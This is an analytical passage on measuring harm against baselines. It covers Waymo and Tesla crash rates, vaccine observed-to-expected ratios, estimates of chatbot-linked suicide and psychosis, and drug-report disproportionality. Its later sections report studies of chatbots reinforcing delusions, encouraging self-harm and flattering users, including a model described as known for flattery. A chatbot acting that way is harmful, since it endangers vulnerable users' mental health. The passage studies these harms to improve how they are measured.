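| Place | Use each city's whole urban area | Gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most |
| Time of day | Not matched | Not matched |

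The last row may make Waymo look worse than it is. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the crashes involving human drivers. This may be because Waymo's cars drive more at night, but the public data on human mileage don't separate night from day.

### The IIHS study of July 2026

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that weren't real crashes, didn't happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving, and two more with incomplete descriptions. That left 736 crashes.

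They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. Counting both gives 159, or 22% of the total. Waymo vehicles accounted for 89 of these, and 64 of those were in driverless operation. Waymo was the only company with usable mileage figures, so it is the only one whose rate the researchers could calculate:

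Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate is therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The results differ widely by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo's rate against the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
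| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

IIHS's press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts Waymo's crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate. That figure is based on two Waymo crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate.

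The overall human rate is not quite comparable to Waymo's because San Francisco accounts for 12% of the human miles but 32% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city makes little difference, lowering the human average to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage to 67%.

The choice of area matters much more in San Francisco. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. Kusano and colleagues used a police-reported rate of 5.86 per million miles for the city's surface streets in 2022, more than double the regional 2.40. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% below the regional baseline but would be 73% below the city one. The disappointing San Francisco result may therefore reflect the choice of baseline more than the cars' performance.

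### How much depends on the reporting filter

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the data before the researchers applied their "reasonable person" test. Over 49.96 million miles, that is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Comparing the federal crash reports directly with police records would therefore make Waymo's cars look much more dangerous than human drivers.

The filter is a matter of judgement, but it would have to be wrong by a wide margin to change the verdict. Waymo would match the human rate if people would have reported 203 of its 372 crashes (4.06 × 49.96), or 55%. The researchers judged that people would have reported 17%. If they had counted only the 25 crashes marked "yes", Waymo's rate would have been 0.5 per million, 88% below the human one.

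Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to recode the federal reports and classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6%. If the count of driverless Waymo crashes rose in the same proportion, it would reach 79, and Waymo's rate would still be 61% lower.

Teoh and colleagues consider their count cautious, partly because only 68% of the crashes they marked "yes" showed any police involvement. But 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those marked "no" also showed police involvement. In total, about 180 crashes did, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Their filter may therefore undercount the companies' crashes a little, although police may also be more likely to turn up when a car has no driver. Any undercount is very unlikely to be large enough to close the gap.

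A more objective rule, such as counting only crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, could be less fair. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the automated one was usually stationary when the other hit it. Companies send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

### Waymo's own figures

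Waymo's latest results cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were down 95%, and crashes that set off an airbag were down 82%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. These figures supersede the company's earlier studies, such as the one by Kusano and colleagues, which found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

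The correction for unreported human crashes makes Waymo's reduction look larger. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

The IIHS study found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%, though its rates were very different, at 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for people. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers would normally leave out someone who complained of pain but then left the scene. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods make different assumptions, but they aren't fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo wrote.

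The gap between the two baselines is widest in San Francisco, where the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's baseline and 1.27 in the IIHS study. In the earlier Waymo study, police data for the city gave a rate of 3.98, and correcting for unreported crashes raised it to 5.82. Giving extra weight to the districts where Waymo drives the most probably accounts for much of the remaining rise to 6.71. The largest step, from 1.27 to 3.98, comes mostly from comparing Waymo with the city instead of the region.

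Empty cars also lower the injury rate. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. An empty car that crashes hurts fewer people, which matters to a city but doesn't make the ride safer for a passenger. Waymo's best evidence that empty cars don't explain its drop in injury crashes is its airbag figure. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injury crashes did.

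### Tesla's motorway miles

Tesla's safety claims for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, compare crash rates from different mixes of roads. InsideEVs reported that Tesla claimed one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot in use in the third quarter of 2024, compared with one per 670,000 miles for all US driving. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* describes Autopilot as about ten times safer than the US average.

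As Electrek (2025) points out, drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while the national figure covers every kind of road. Suppose people have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, and drive a third of their miles on motorways. Their average is 1.5. A system that crashes as often as people do on each kind of road, but does 90% of its driving on motorways, has a rate of 0.65, so it looks 57% safer than people even though it prevents no crashes.

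Road type is one of several mismatches. In a letter to NHTSA about Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but used a national figure that covers any crash in which a vehicle needed towing. Tesla also compared its cars with a much older national fleet. Tesla has since separated highway miles from other miles, but Koopman warns in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that "highway" is ambiguous. Interstates are often the safest roads and state highways the most dangerous, and their death rates can differ fivefold or more.

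The safety advantage looks smaller when the baseline cars are more like the ones being judged. Tesla's *Article 39* compares Full Self-Driving (FSD) with manually driven Teslas on the same classes of road. FSD had 71–90% fewer major collisions than Teslas without active safety features, but only 40–69% fewer than Teslas with them. Both comparisons measure FSD with a human supervising it.

An unmatched comparison can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver, which implies that the robotaxis crash four times as often. If 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, the rate would be about 3.8 per million miles, close to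 the human rate of 3.48 that the IIHS study found in Austin. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, the month the service began. We can't tell whether the robotaxis are worse than human drivers, or by how much, without sorting the crashes by severity.

### The average driver or a careful one

The human rates above include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. They consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that beating the average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

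Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that the average human driver is an unacceptable standard and that cities should invest in public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. It also objects that crash counts leave out robotaxis that block emergency vehicles or pass school buses, and that Waymo's cars add traffic by driving empty. By contrast, in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record.

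Extra traffic from robotaxis is unlikely to cancel their safety benefit if they replace other cars. On Waymo's figures, they could drive up to 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced without increasing injury crashes (3.77 ÷ 0.67). Extra traffic is a much stronger objection if robotaxis replace bus and train journeys.

The average driver is the right baseline for a city that wants to know whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes. A sober, attentive person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi needs a stricter baseline, the crash rate of other sober, attentive drivers. Nobody can calculate that rate reliably, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. But an analyst can test how much the choice of baseline might matter. If impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have half of the crashes, the other drivers' rate is 2.3 per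 million miles (4.06 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9), and Waymo's 1.28 is still 43% lower. Waymo would lose its advantage only if that 10% of driving accounted for at least about 72% of crashes.

Waymo has also built computer models of careful drivers. One, called NIEON, is never impaired and always has its eyes on the danger, a standard that no real person sustains (Waymo, 2022). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's software against this model in simulations based on real fatal crashes. Across 16 conflicts, the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model removed 84%. The software did better in every case. However, the test measured how well the software responded to other people's dangerous driving, so it doesn't show how often the software creates a danger itself.

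In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also simulates how a "careful and competent" driver revises their beliefs as a situation develops, allows for uncertainty about what others will do, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can slow down before a conflict begins, and it runs without human annotators, so Waymo could use it on thousands of scenarios.

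A model like this gives a fixed standard that doesn't get easier in a city with more drunk drivers. Its weakness is that Waymo helped write the test it uses to judge its own cars. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, which lets outsiders examine the assumptions. But its announcement includes no results comparing its cars with ReD.

The best independent evidence of how carefully Waymo's cars drive is the kind of crashes they have. In the IIHS study, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, although this figure rests on only two crashes. The researchers judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor, or possibly so, in 10 of the 64 crashes. A careful driver would be expected to show this pattern, because it is easier to avoid hitting other vehicles than to avoid being hit.

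### Crash reports without mileage

In the IIHS data, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, and Cruise, a rival that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, had 41. The researchers couldn't work out which company's cars were safer per mile, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejected adding mileage to the current order. The agency calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, since one crash can expose a fault however far the fleet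 has driven. But without mileage, the public can't tell whether most fleets are getting safer as they grow. That may change. Mondaq reports that NHTSA will consider requiring fleet sizes and mileage in its planned rule to replace the order.

Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It finds that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The comparison covers every company that files reports, but it can't show which company is the most dangerous, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

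### What carries over to chatbots

Uneven reporting probably distorts comparisons of chatbots with people even more than comparisons of cars. A chatbot's logs preserve every dangerous answer, while most mistakes in a telephone call leave no record unless someone complains. In the invented dosing example, the chatbot gave 30 dangerous answers per 100,000 users, and the nurses' recorded rate was 10. If supervisors noticed only a quarter of the nurses' mistakes, their true rate would be 40, and the chatbot would be safer. An analyst should therefore review a random sample of calls and conversations by the same rules.

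The same matching steps apply to chatbots. Just as driverless cars should be compared with human drivers on similar roads, a chatbot should be compared with nurses who answer questions on similar topics and of similar difficulty. Its users should also resemble the nurses' callers in age and health. Where a match isn't possible, an analyst can calculate how large the mismatch would have to be to reverse the result, as with the 55% of Waymo crashes.

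Other parts of the method don't carry over. A mile means much the same for a robotaxi and a human driver, but a conversation with a chatbot can be very different from a call to a nurse. Most crashes are obvious within seconds, while a person who follows bad medical advice may fall ill weeks later without the company finding out. A reference model of a careful adviser would also be harder to build than ReD. Drivers broadly agree that a car should avoid a collision, but the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed.

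Chatbot companies, like most driverless-car companies, rarely publish the exposure data that outsiders need. Lin and colleagues note that the company that runs a system usually has the best data for judging it, but also has an interest in the verdict. Waymo reduces this problem by publishing its mileage and a list of its crashes that outsiders can check against the federal reports. A chatbot company could similarly publish monthly counts of conversations by topic. It couldn't publish the conversations themselves, so an independent auditor would need access to a random sample to do the kind of reading that Teoh and colleagues did for crashes.

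## Testing whether harms among users exceed what chance would produce

When a Waymo car hits another vehicle, nobody doubts that the Waymo was involved. When a chatbot user dies by suicide or becomes psychotic, the chatbot may have had nothing to do with it, because both things also happen to people who have never used one. Researchers who monitor vaccines and medicines face the same problem. They start by working out how many cases they would have seen anyway:

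expected cases = background rate × person-time at risk

observed-to-expected ratio = observed cases ÷ expected cases

A ratio well above 1 is a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove that the product caused the extra cases, because the background rate may come from people who differ from the product's users.

### Six clots after the Janssen vaccine

By 12 April 2021, Americans had received 6.86 million doses of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine, and six recipients had developed a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, calculated for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) whether six cases were more than chance would produce.

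All six cases were in women aged 18 to 48, so he used the 1.4 million doses given to women aged 20 to 50. He assumed a risk period of 20.5 days (half of 41), or 5.6% of a year, which gives about 79,000 person-years. Estimates of the background rate of these clots ranged from 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 people a year, so he expected between 0.4 and 1.6 cases. The six cases were therefore 3.8 to 15 times the expected number. Even at the highest background rate, chance would produce six or more cases only about 0.6% of the time.

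At least one of the women was 18, which is outside the denominator's age range. Leaving her out lowers the ratios to between 3.2 and 13, which doesn't change the conclusion. The choice of group and event matters much more. The first row below applies Shimabukuro's method to everyone who had the vaccine. The last row uses a background rate from Finland, where Hovi, Palmu and colleagues found 1.66 of these clots per 100,000 person-years but only 0.23 with low platelets (*Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, 2023).

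| Group and event | Expected cases | Six cases against the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients, any clot of this kind | 1.9 to 7.7 | 0.8 to 3.1 times |
| Women aged 20–50, any clot of this kind | 0.4 to 1.6 | 3.8 to 15 times |
| Women aged 20–50, clots with low platelets | About 0.2 | About 33 times |

Six clots among all recipients could have been a coincidence, but all six patients also had low platelets, and that combination is too rare on its own for chance to explain six cases. An analyst who picks an age group after seeing the cases will exaggerate the ratio. Counting only clots with low platelets was not arbitrary, because doctors had already seen the same combination after AstraZeneca's similar vaccine.

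The six cases came from a reporting system that misses some events, so the true number may have been higher. The same system had no reports of clots with low platelets after 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, compared with about 160 expected at Janssen's reporting rate. The CDC and FDA recommended a pause on 13 April, and vaccination later resumed with warnings about the clots.

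Analysts can easily overlook time at risk when they compare observed harms with a background rate. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* reports 222 clots in the brain or abdomen among 34 million European recipients of AstraZeneca's vaccine, or 6.5 per million, and comments that this might still be within the background rate of roughly 3 to 23 per million. But the background rate covers a whole year. If the average recipient had been at risk for a month, the expected figure would be 0.3 to 1.9 per million, well below the 6.5 reported.

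Excess harm is much harder to detect when the event is common. In *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Catalonia*, researchers counted 182 deep vein clots after a first dose of the Pfizer vaccine and expected 176. The ratio was close to 1, at 1.03, but the top of its 95% confidence interval (0.89 to 1.19) allows for about 33 extra clots, more than five times the number that halted the Janssen vaccine. After the second dose, the ratio was 0.80. A likely reason is that people who returned for another dose were healthier than the population used to calculate the background rate. A baseline error of that size would hide any small increase in risk.

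### Suicide among a billion users

Suicide is closer to the deep vein clots than to the Janssen ones. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about 72,000 of them a year would have died by suicide if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. With a billion weekly users, the figure is 90,000 a year, or about 1,700 a week. Many people will have used ChatGPT shortly before their deaths by coincidence.

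These figures assume that users resemble the world's population, which they don't. The US suicide rate is 14.2 per 100,000, according to VUMC News' *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025), so we should expect more deaths if many of a product's users are American. The expected number also depends on users' ages. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and very few of them die by suicide, so the rate among everyone else is about 12 per 100,000.

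| Assumption about one billion users | Expected suicides a year |
|---|---|
| Same rate as the whole world | 90,000 |
| A fifth have the US rate, the rest the world rate | 100,000 |
| Same rate as people aged 15 and over worldwide | 120,000 |
| All have the US rate | 142,000 |

To calculate a baseline suicide rate for chatbot users, an analyst needs the rate for each age group, weighted by the number of users in it. Many of those users are teenagers. AJMC, a US health-care publication, cites a survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. It also notes that suicide is the second leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 24, but that ranking doesn't mean young people have an especially high suicide rate, because few of them die of any cause.

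If chatbots raised the suicide rate among a billion users by 1%, there would be 900 more deaths a year, or 720 at the earlier user count. A yearly total of 90,000 varies by about 600 in either direction by chance, so an analyst who knew the expected number exactly could only just detect the rise. But nobody knows that number exactly. Estimates based on the assumptions in the table differ by more than 50,000 deaths, and a 1% error in the background rate is enough to create or hide the whole effect. An unremarkable total is therefore consistent with chatbots causing 900 deaths a year, preventing 900, or causing 2,000 and preventing 2,000.

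The observed number is missing as well. The three individual cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the OECD's database for 2025 involved harm to four people. These four can't be compared with the 72,000, which includes every user who dies by suicide, because they are only the people whose harm somebody publicly linked to a chatbot. Dividing four by 72,000 would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT had prevented almost every suicide among its users. The CDC avoided this mistake by comparing all known clots after vaccination with all expected clots, whether or not anyone blamed the vaccine. Doing the same for suicide would require linking death records to chatbot accounts.

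Narrowing the event is harder for chatbots than it was for the Janssen vaccine, where analysts could use platelet counts. An analyst could count only deaths that followed a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged suicide. That event can't happen without chatbots, so its background rate is zero by definition and any case would look like an excess. Such a case is serious evidence that the chatbot behaved badly, but someone still has to judge whether the person would otherwise have lived.

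### A survey of friends and relatives

Psychosis means losing touch with reality, for example through delusions or hallucinations. In pooled studies, the incidence of all psychotic disorders is 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, about 266,000 of a billion chatbot users would become psychotic for the first time each year, with a range of 220,000 to 317,000 from the confidence interval alone.

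In 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how many cases of psychosis involve chatbots. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he recruited 4,156 readers for a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends as close. They reported 77 cases.

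Alexander assumed that each respondent had 150 such contacts, or 623,400 in total, which gives one case per 8,100 people. He treated this as roughly a year's worth of cases and rounded it to 1 in 10,000 a year. Of the 66 cases that readers described clearly enough to classify, six didn't seem psychotic, and the others fell into four groups.

| Alexander's classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
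| Had other major risk factors, such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factors, acquired odd ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, became fully psychotic | 6 |

Counting only the last group, he estimated 1 in 100,000 a year.

To check the method, Alexander also asked respondents how many of their contacts had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%, which suggests that 150 contacts is a reasonable guess. But people often hide a psychotic episode, so their friends are less likely to know about it than to know their name. Respondents might also count a dramatic breakdown that happened to someone outside their closest 100 friends, which would push the estimate up.

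The time period is uncertain too. If the 77 cases built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high. Alexander acknowledges that his readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people, and he offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Alexander's denominator is all acquaintances, whether or not they used chatbots. If half of them did, the rate among users would double to about 25 per 100,000. That is close to the background rate of 26.6, but the two can't be compared, because Alexander's number includes people who were already ill and people who merely acquired odd ideas, and it leaves out everyone who became psychotic without a chatbot.

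At the background rate, about 166 of the 623,400 contacts would have become psychotic for the first time in a year. The survey could have compared observed with expected cases if it had covered every new case of psychosis, but it would probably still have been too small to detect six or seven cases beyond the expected 166.

### Two studies of health records

Health records have a firmer denominator because hospitals count their patients. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found them in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of these patients, the notes suggested that chatbot use might have worsened their condition. Eleven of those cases involved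 delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their symptoms.

The 38 cases are 0.07% of the patients, but that figure doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot while mentally ill. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes contain only what came up, which Østergaard calls "the tip of the iceberg". The researchers also don't know how many of the patients used chatbots. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, there are few estimates of how many patients use chatbots for their mental health. If a quarter of the Danish patients used them, 38 cases would be about 0.28% of users. Comparing the 38 with the 32 would also be misleading, because clinicians have more reason to write down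 a problem than a pleasant chat.

The second study comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 (0.013%) of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 had psychosis linked to chatbot use. According to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched the records for AI keywords, kept patients with a primary diagnosis that included psychosis, and had three raters read the notes. Of the 73 patients this left, 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use, 17 used AI in a way that seemed neutral, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot.

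In 64% of the linked cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified the patient's existing symptoms. They seldom judged that it had triggered new ones.

The data don't fully support the headline in Psychiatric News. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. These are shares of the patients found, but judging whether AI psychosis is more common in a first episode requires knowing what share of all Vanderbilt's first-episode patients had it. First-episode patients may also be younger and use chatbots more, and doctors may question them more closely about what has recently changed in their lives.

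| Source | Cases | Denominator | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's survey | 77 with AI psychosis, as judged by people close to them | 623,400 assumed contacts | 12 |
| Danish records | 11 with delusions | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 20 |
| Vanderbilt records | 28 with AI psychosis | 215,712 mental health patients | 13 |

The three methods give similar rates in the last column, which is suspicious because psychiatric patients ought to have a much higher rate than people's friends and colleagues. Either the records miss most cases or the survey counts too many, and probably both are true.

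### Whether the cases are unsurprising

Sceptics argue that a product with a billion users will inevitably have many users who become psychotic. Roughly 1 in 250 people has an ongoing psychotic illness, which would be four million of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week is well below that rate. People who are becoming psychotic also often build their delusions out of whatever is around them, so a patient who once worried about satellites might now worry about chatbots. In support of this, 28 Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Some sceptics add that something else would have triggered psychosis in many of those affected.

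This is a good argument against treating the number of known cases as proof of an epidemic, but it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Suppose Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year applied to users, and chatbots caused all of those cases. A billion users would then have 10,000 extra cases a year, raising the expected total from 266,000 to 276,000, which is still well within the range of 220,000 to 317,000. The sceptics could therefore be right about the totals even if chatbots were making 10,000 people psychotic a year.

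Incidence also leaves out people who were already ill. If chatbots mostly amplify existing symptoms, as the Vanderbilt raters judged, they could cause a lot of harm without adding new cases. Relapses, hospital admissions and the length of episodes would be better outcomes to measure.

Accounts from the public also don't show how many of those affected were healthy beforehand. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from users and people who knew them, and only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. In Alexander's survey, 19 of the 60 people (32%) already had a psychotic illness. The difference may come from who chose to report and what they knew or thought worth mentioning.

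### Designs that could show causation

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Better evidence would have to separate the effects of chatbots from the traits of people who use them heavily.

Vaccine researchers often test for excess harm with a self-controlled design, which compares each person with themselves at another time. Anything that stays the same about a person, such as their genes or a long-standing illness, can't explain a difference between the two periods. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* cites a study of this kind from England, Scotland and Wales. Brain clots were 1.93 times as frequent in the 28 days after AstraZeneca's vaccine as at other times (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 3.11), with no rise after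 Pfizer's.

For chatbots, suppose researchers study 120 people who had a psychotic episode, and that weeks of heavy chatbot use make up 20% of the time observed. If 40 of the episodes began in those weeks, the rate ratio is (40 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (80 ÷ 0.8), or 2. An approaching clot doesn't lead people to get vaccinated, but someone on the verge of psychosis may stop sleeping and start talking to a chatbot all night. In that case, the illness would be causing the heavy use. Researchers would need to check whether use rose before or after the first symptoms. For suicide, they could compare the weeks before a death only with earlier weeks in the same person's life.

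A dose-response pattern, where more use goes with more harm, has the same weakness, and so do the surveys that Morrin cites. Following people over time helps. In one study of adults, designed to imitate a randomised trial, those who used generative AI several times a week had almost the same change in depression scores as everyone else. The difference was 0.18 points in the frequent users' favour on a 27-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.94 better to 0.59 worse). But only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants completed the second survey, and the average would hardly change if a few people became severely ill.

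Chat logs can help establish the order of events because they are dated and record what the person believed at each point. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford are using them for this purpose. One of them, Karthik Sarma, calls working out the order a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Logs also need a comparison group. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) summarises an analysis of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. That analysis can show how a chatbot reinforces a delusion, but not how often people who had similar conversations stayed well.

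Another approach is to compare harms before and after a product change, since users don't choose when a company replaces its model. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. But the months after the release made up 57% of the study period, so 16 cases would have fallen there if they had been spread evenly. Chatbot use grew over the same period, and doctors became more aware of the problem, either of which could account for the other eight. ChatGPT was also the matching keyword for only about half of the patients with AI psychosis.

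A staggered release would be much more informative. If a company gave a new model to some users months before others, both groups would experience the same growth in use and the same news coverage. Choosing the groups at random would also remove the need for an outside background rate.

Suppose a company gave half of its billion users an old model and the other half a new one for a year, and the old model raised suicides by 1%. At a baseline of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the group with the new model would have about 45,000 and the group with the old model about 45,450. Chance alone often produces a gap of up to about 590 between groups that size, so even an experiment this large would probably miss the effect.

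The harm would be far easier to detect if it fell on a group that the company could identify in advance. Suppose all 450 extra deaths were among users whose earlier messages had shown signs of crisis, and each half had 5,000 expected suicides in that group. The company would then be comparing 5,450 deaths with 5,000, and chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 200. The company would have to choose the group before changing the model, because a new model could change what users tell it.

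As of December 2026, no self-controlled study or staggered comparison of chatbots and psychosis appears to have been published. Either would need chatbot accounts linked to medical records, which requires users' consent or strict legal safeguards. A company couldn't ethically give people a model it believed to be more dangerous, but it could release a safer one in stages, as many companies already do with new models.

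## Using incident reports when the number of users is unknown

People outside an AI company usually can't link its accounts to medical records, so they must rely on reports of harm, often without knowing how many people use the product. Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but its database doesn't show how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone.

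### How drug regulators manage without a denominator

Regulators compare a drug's reports with the reports about all other drugs. In an invented example, a database holds 1,000 reports about drug X, 30 of which concern liver failure.

| Invented reports | Liver failure | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of drug X's reports that concern liver failure, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

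PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 200,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common rule for flagging a drug. The PRR must be at least 2, there must be at least three reports, and the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the count departs from what chance would produce, must be at least 4. Drug X meets all three conditions, with a chi-square of about 38. The European database uses a similar measure to the PRR, the reporting odds ratio, according to slides from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. For drug X, this ratio is (30 × 198,000) ÷ (970 × 2,000), or 3.1.

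The PRR doesn't depend on how many people take the drug. If twice as many people took drug X, or if its users became twice as likely to report any side effect, the 30 and the 970 would both double and the PRR would still be 3.

But the PRR doesn't measure risk. If the manufacturer fixed a fault that caused half of the other 970 reports, the PRR would rise to 5.8, even though liver failure would be no more common. A drug that caused every side effect ten times as often as other drugs would have a PRR of about 1. A high ratio is therefore a reason for clinicians to read the individual reports. The review cites a check of 100 published studies, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused the harm or used the ratios to compare drugs' safety.

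Voluntary reports work best for rare events that drugs often cause. They work badly for common events such as heart attacks, because a doctor has little reason to suspect a drug when an older patient has one. The review cites research finding that health records could have revealed the heart attack risk from the painkiller rofecoxib about four years before voluntary reports did. Suicide among chatbot users is more like a heart attack in this respect, since nobody may think to check the person's chats.

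### Publicity and lawsuits

News coverage can quickly multiply reports. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* examined reports from New Zealand about a switch to a generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. The national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage and 79 a month while television stories were running. Some of the increase may have been real symptoms caused by the coverage rather than the tablets, since people who expect side effects are more likely to feel them (the "nocebo" effect).

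Publicity distorts the PRR when it affects some kinds of report more than others. In the invented database, two changes in reporting would alter the result for drug X even if nobody else were harmed.

| Change in reporting | PRR for drug X and liver failure |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| News stories bring in five times as many reports of liver failure on drug X | 13 |
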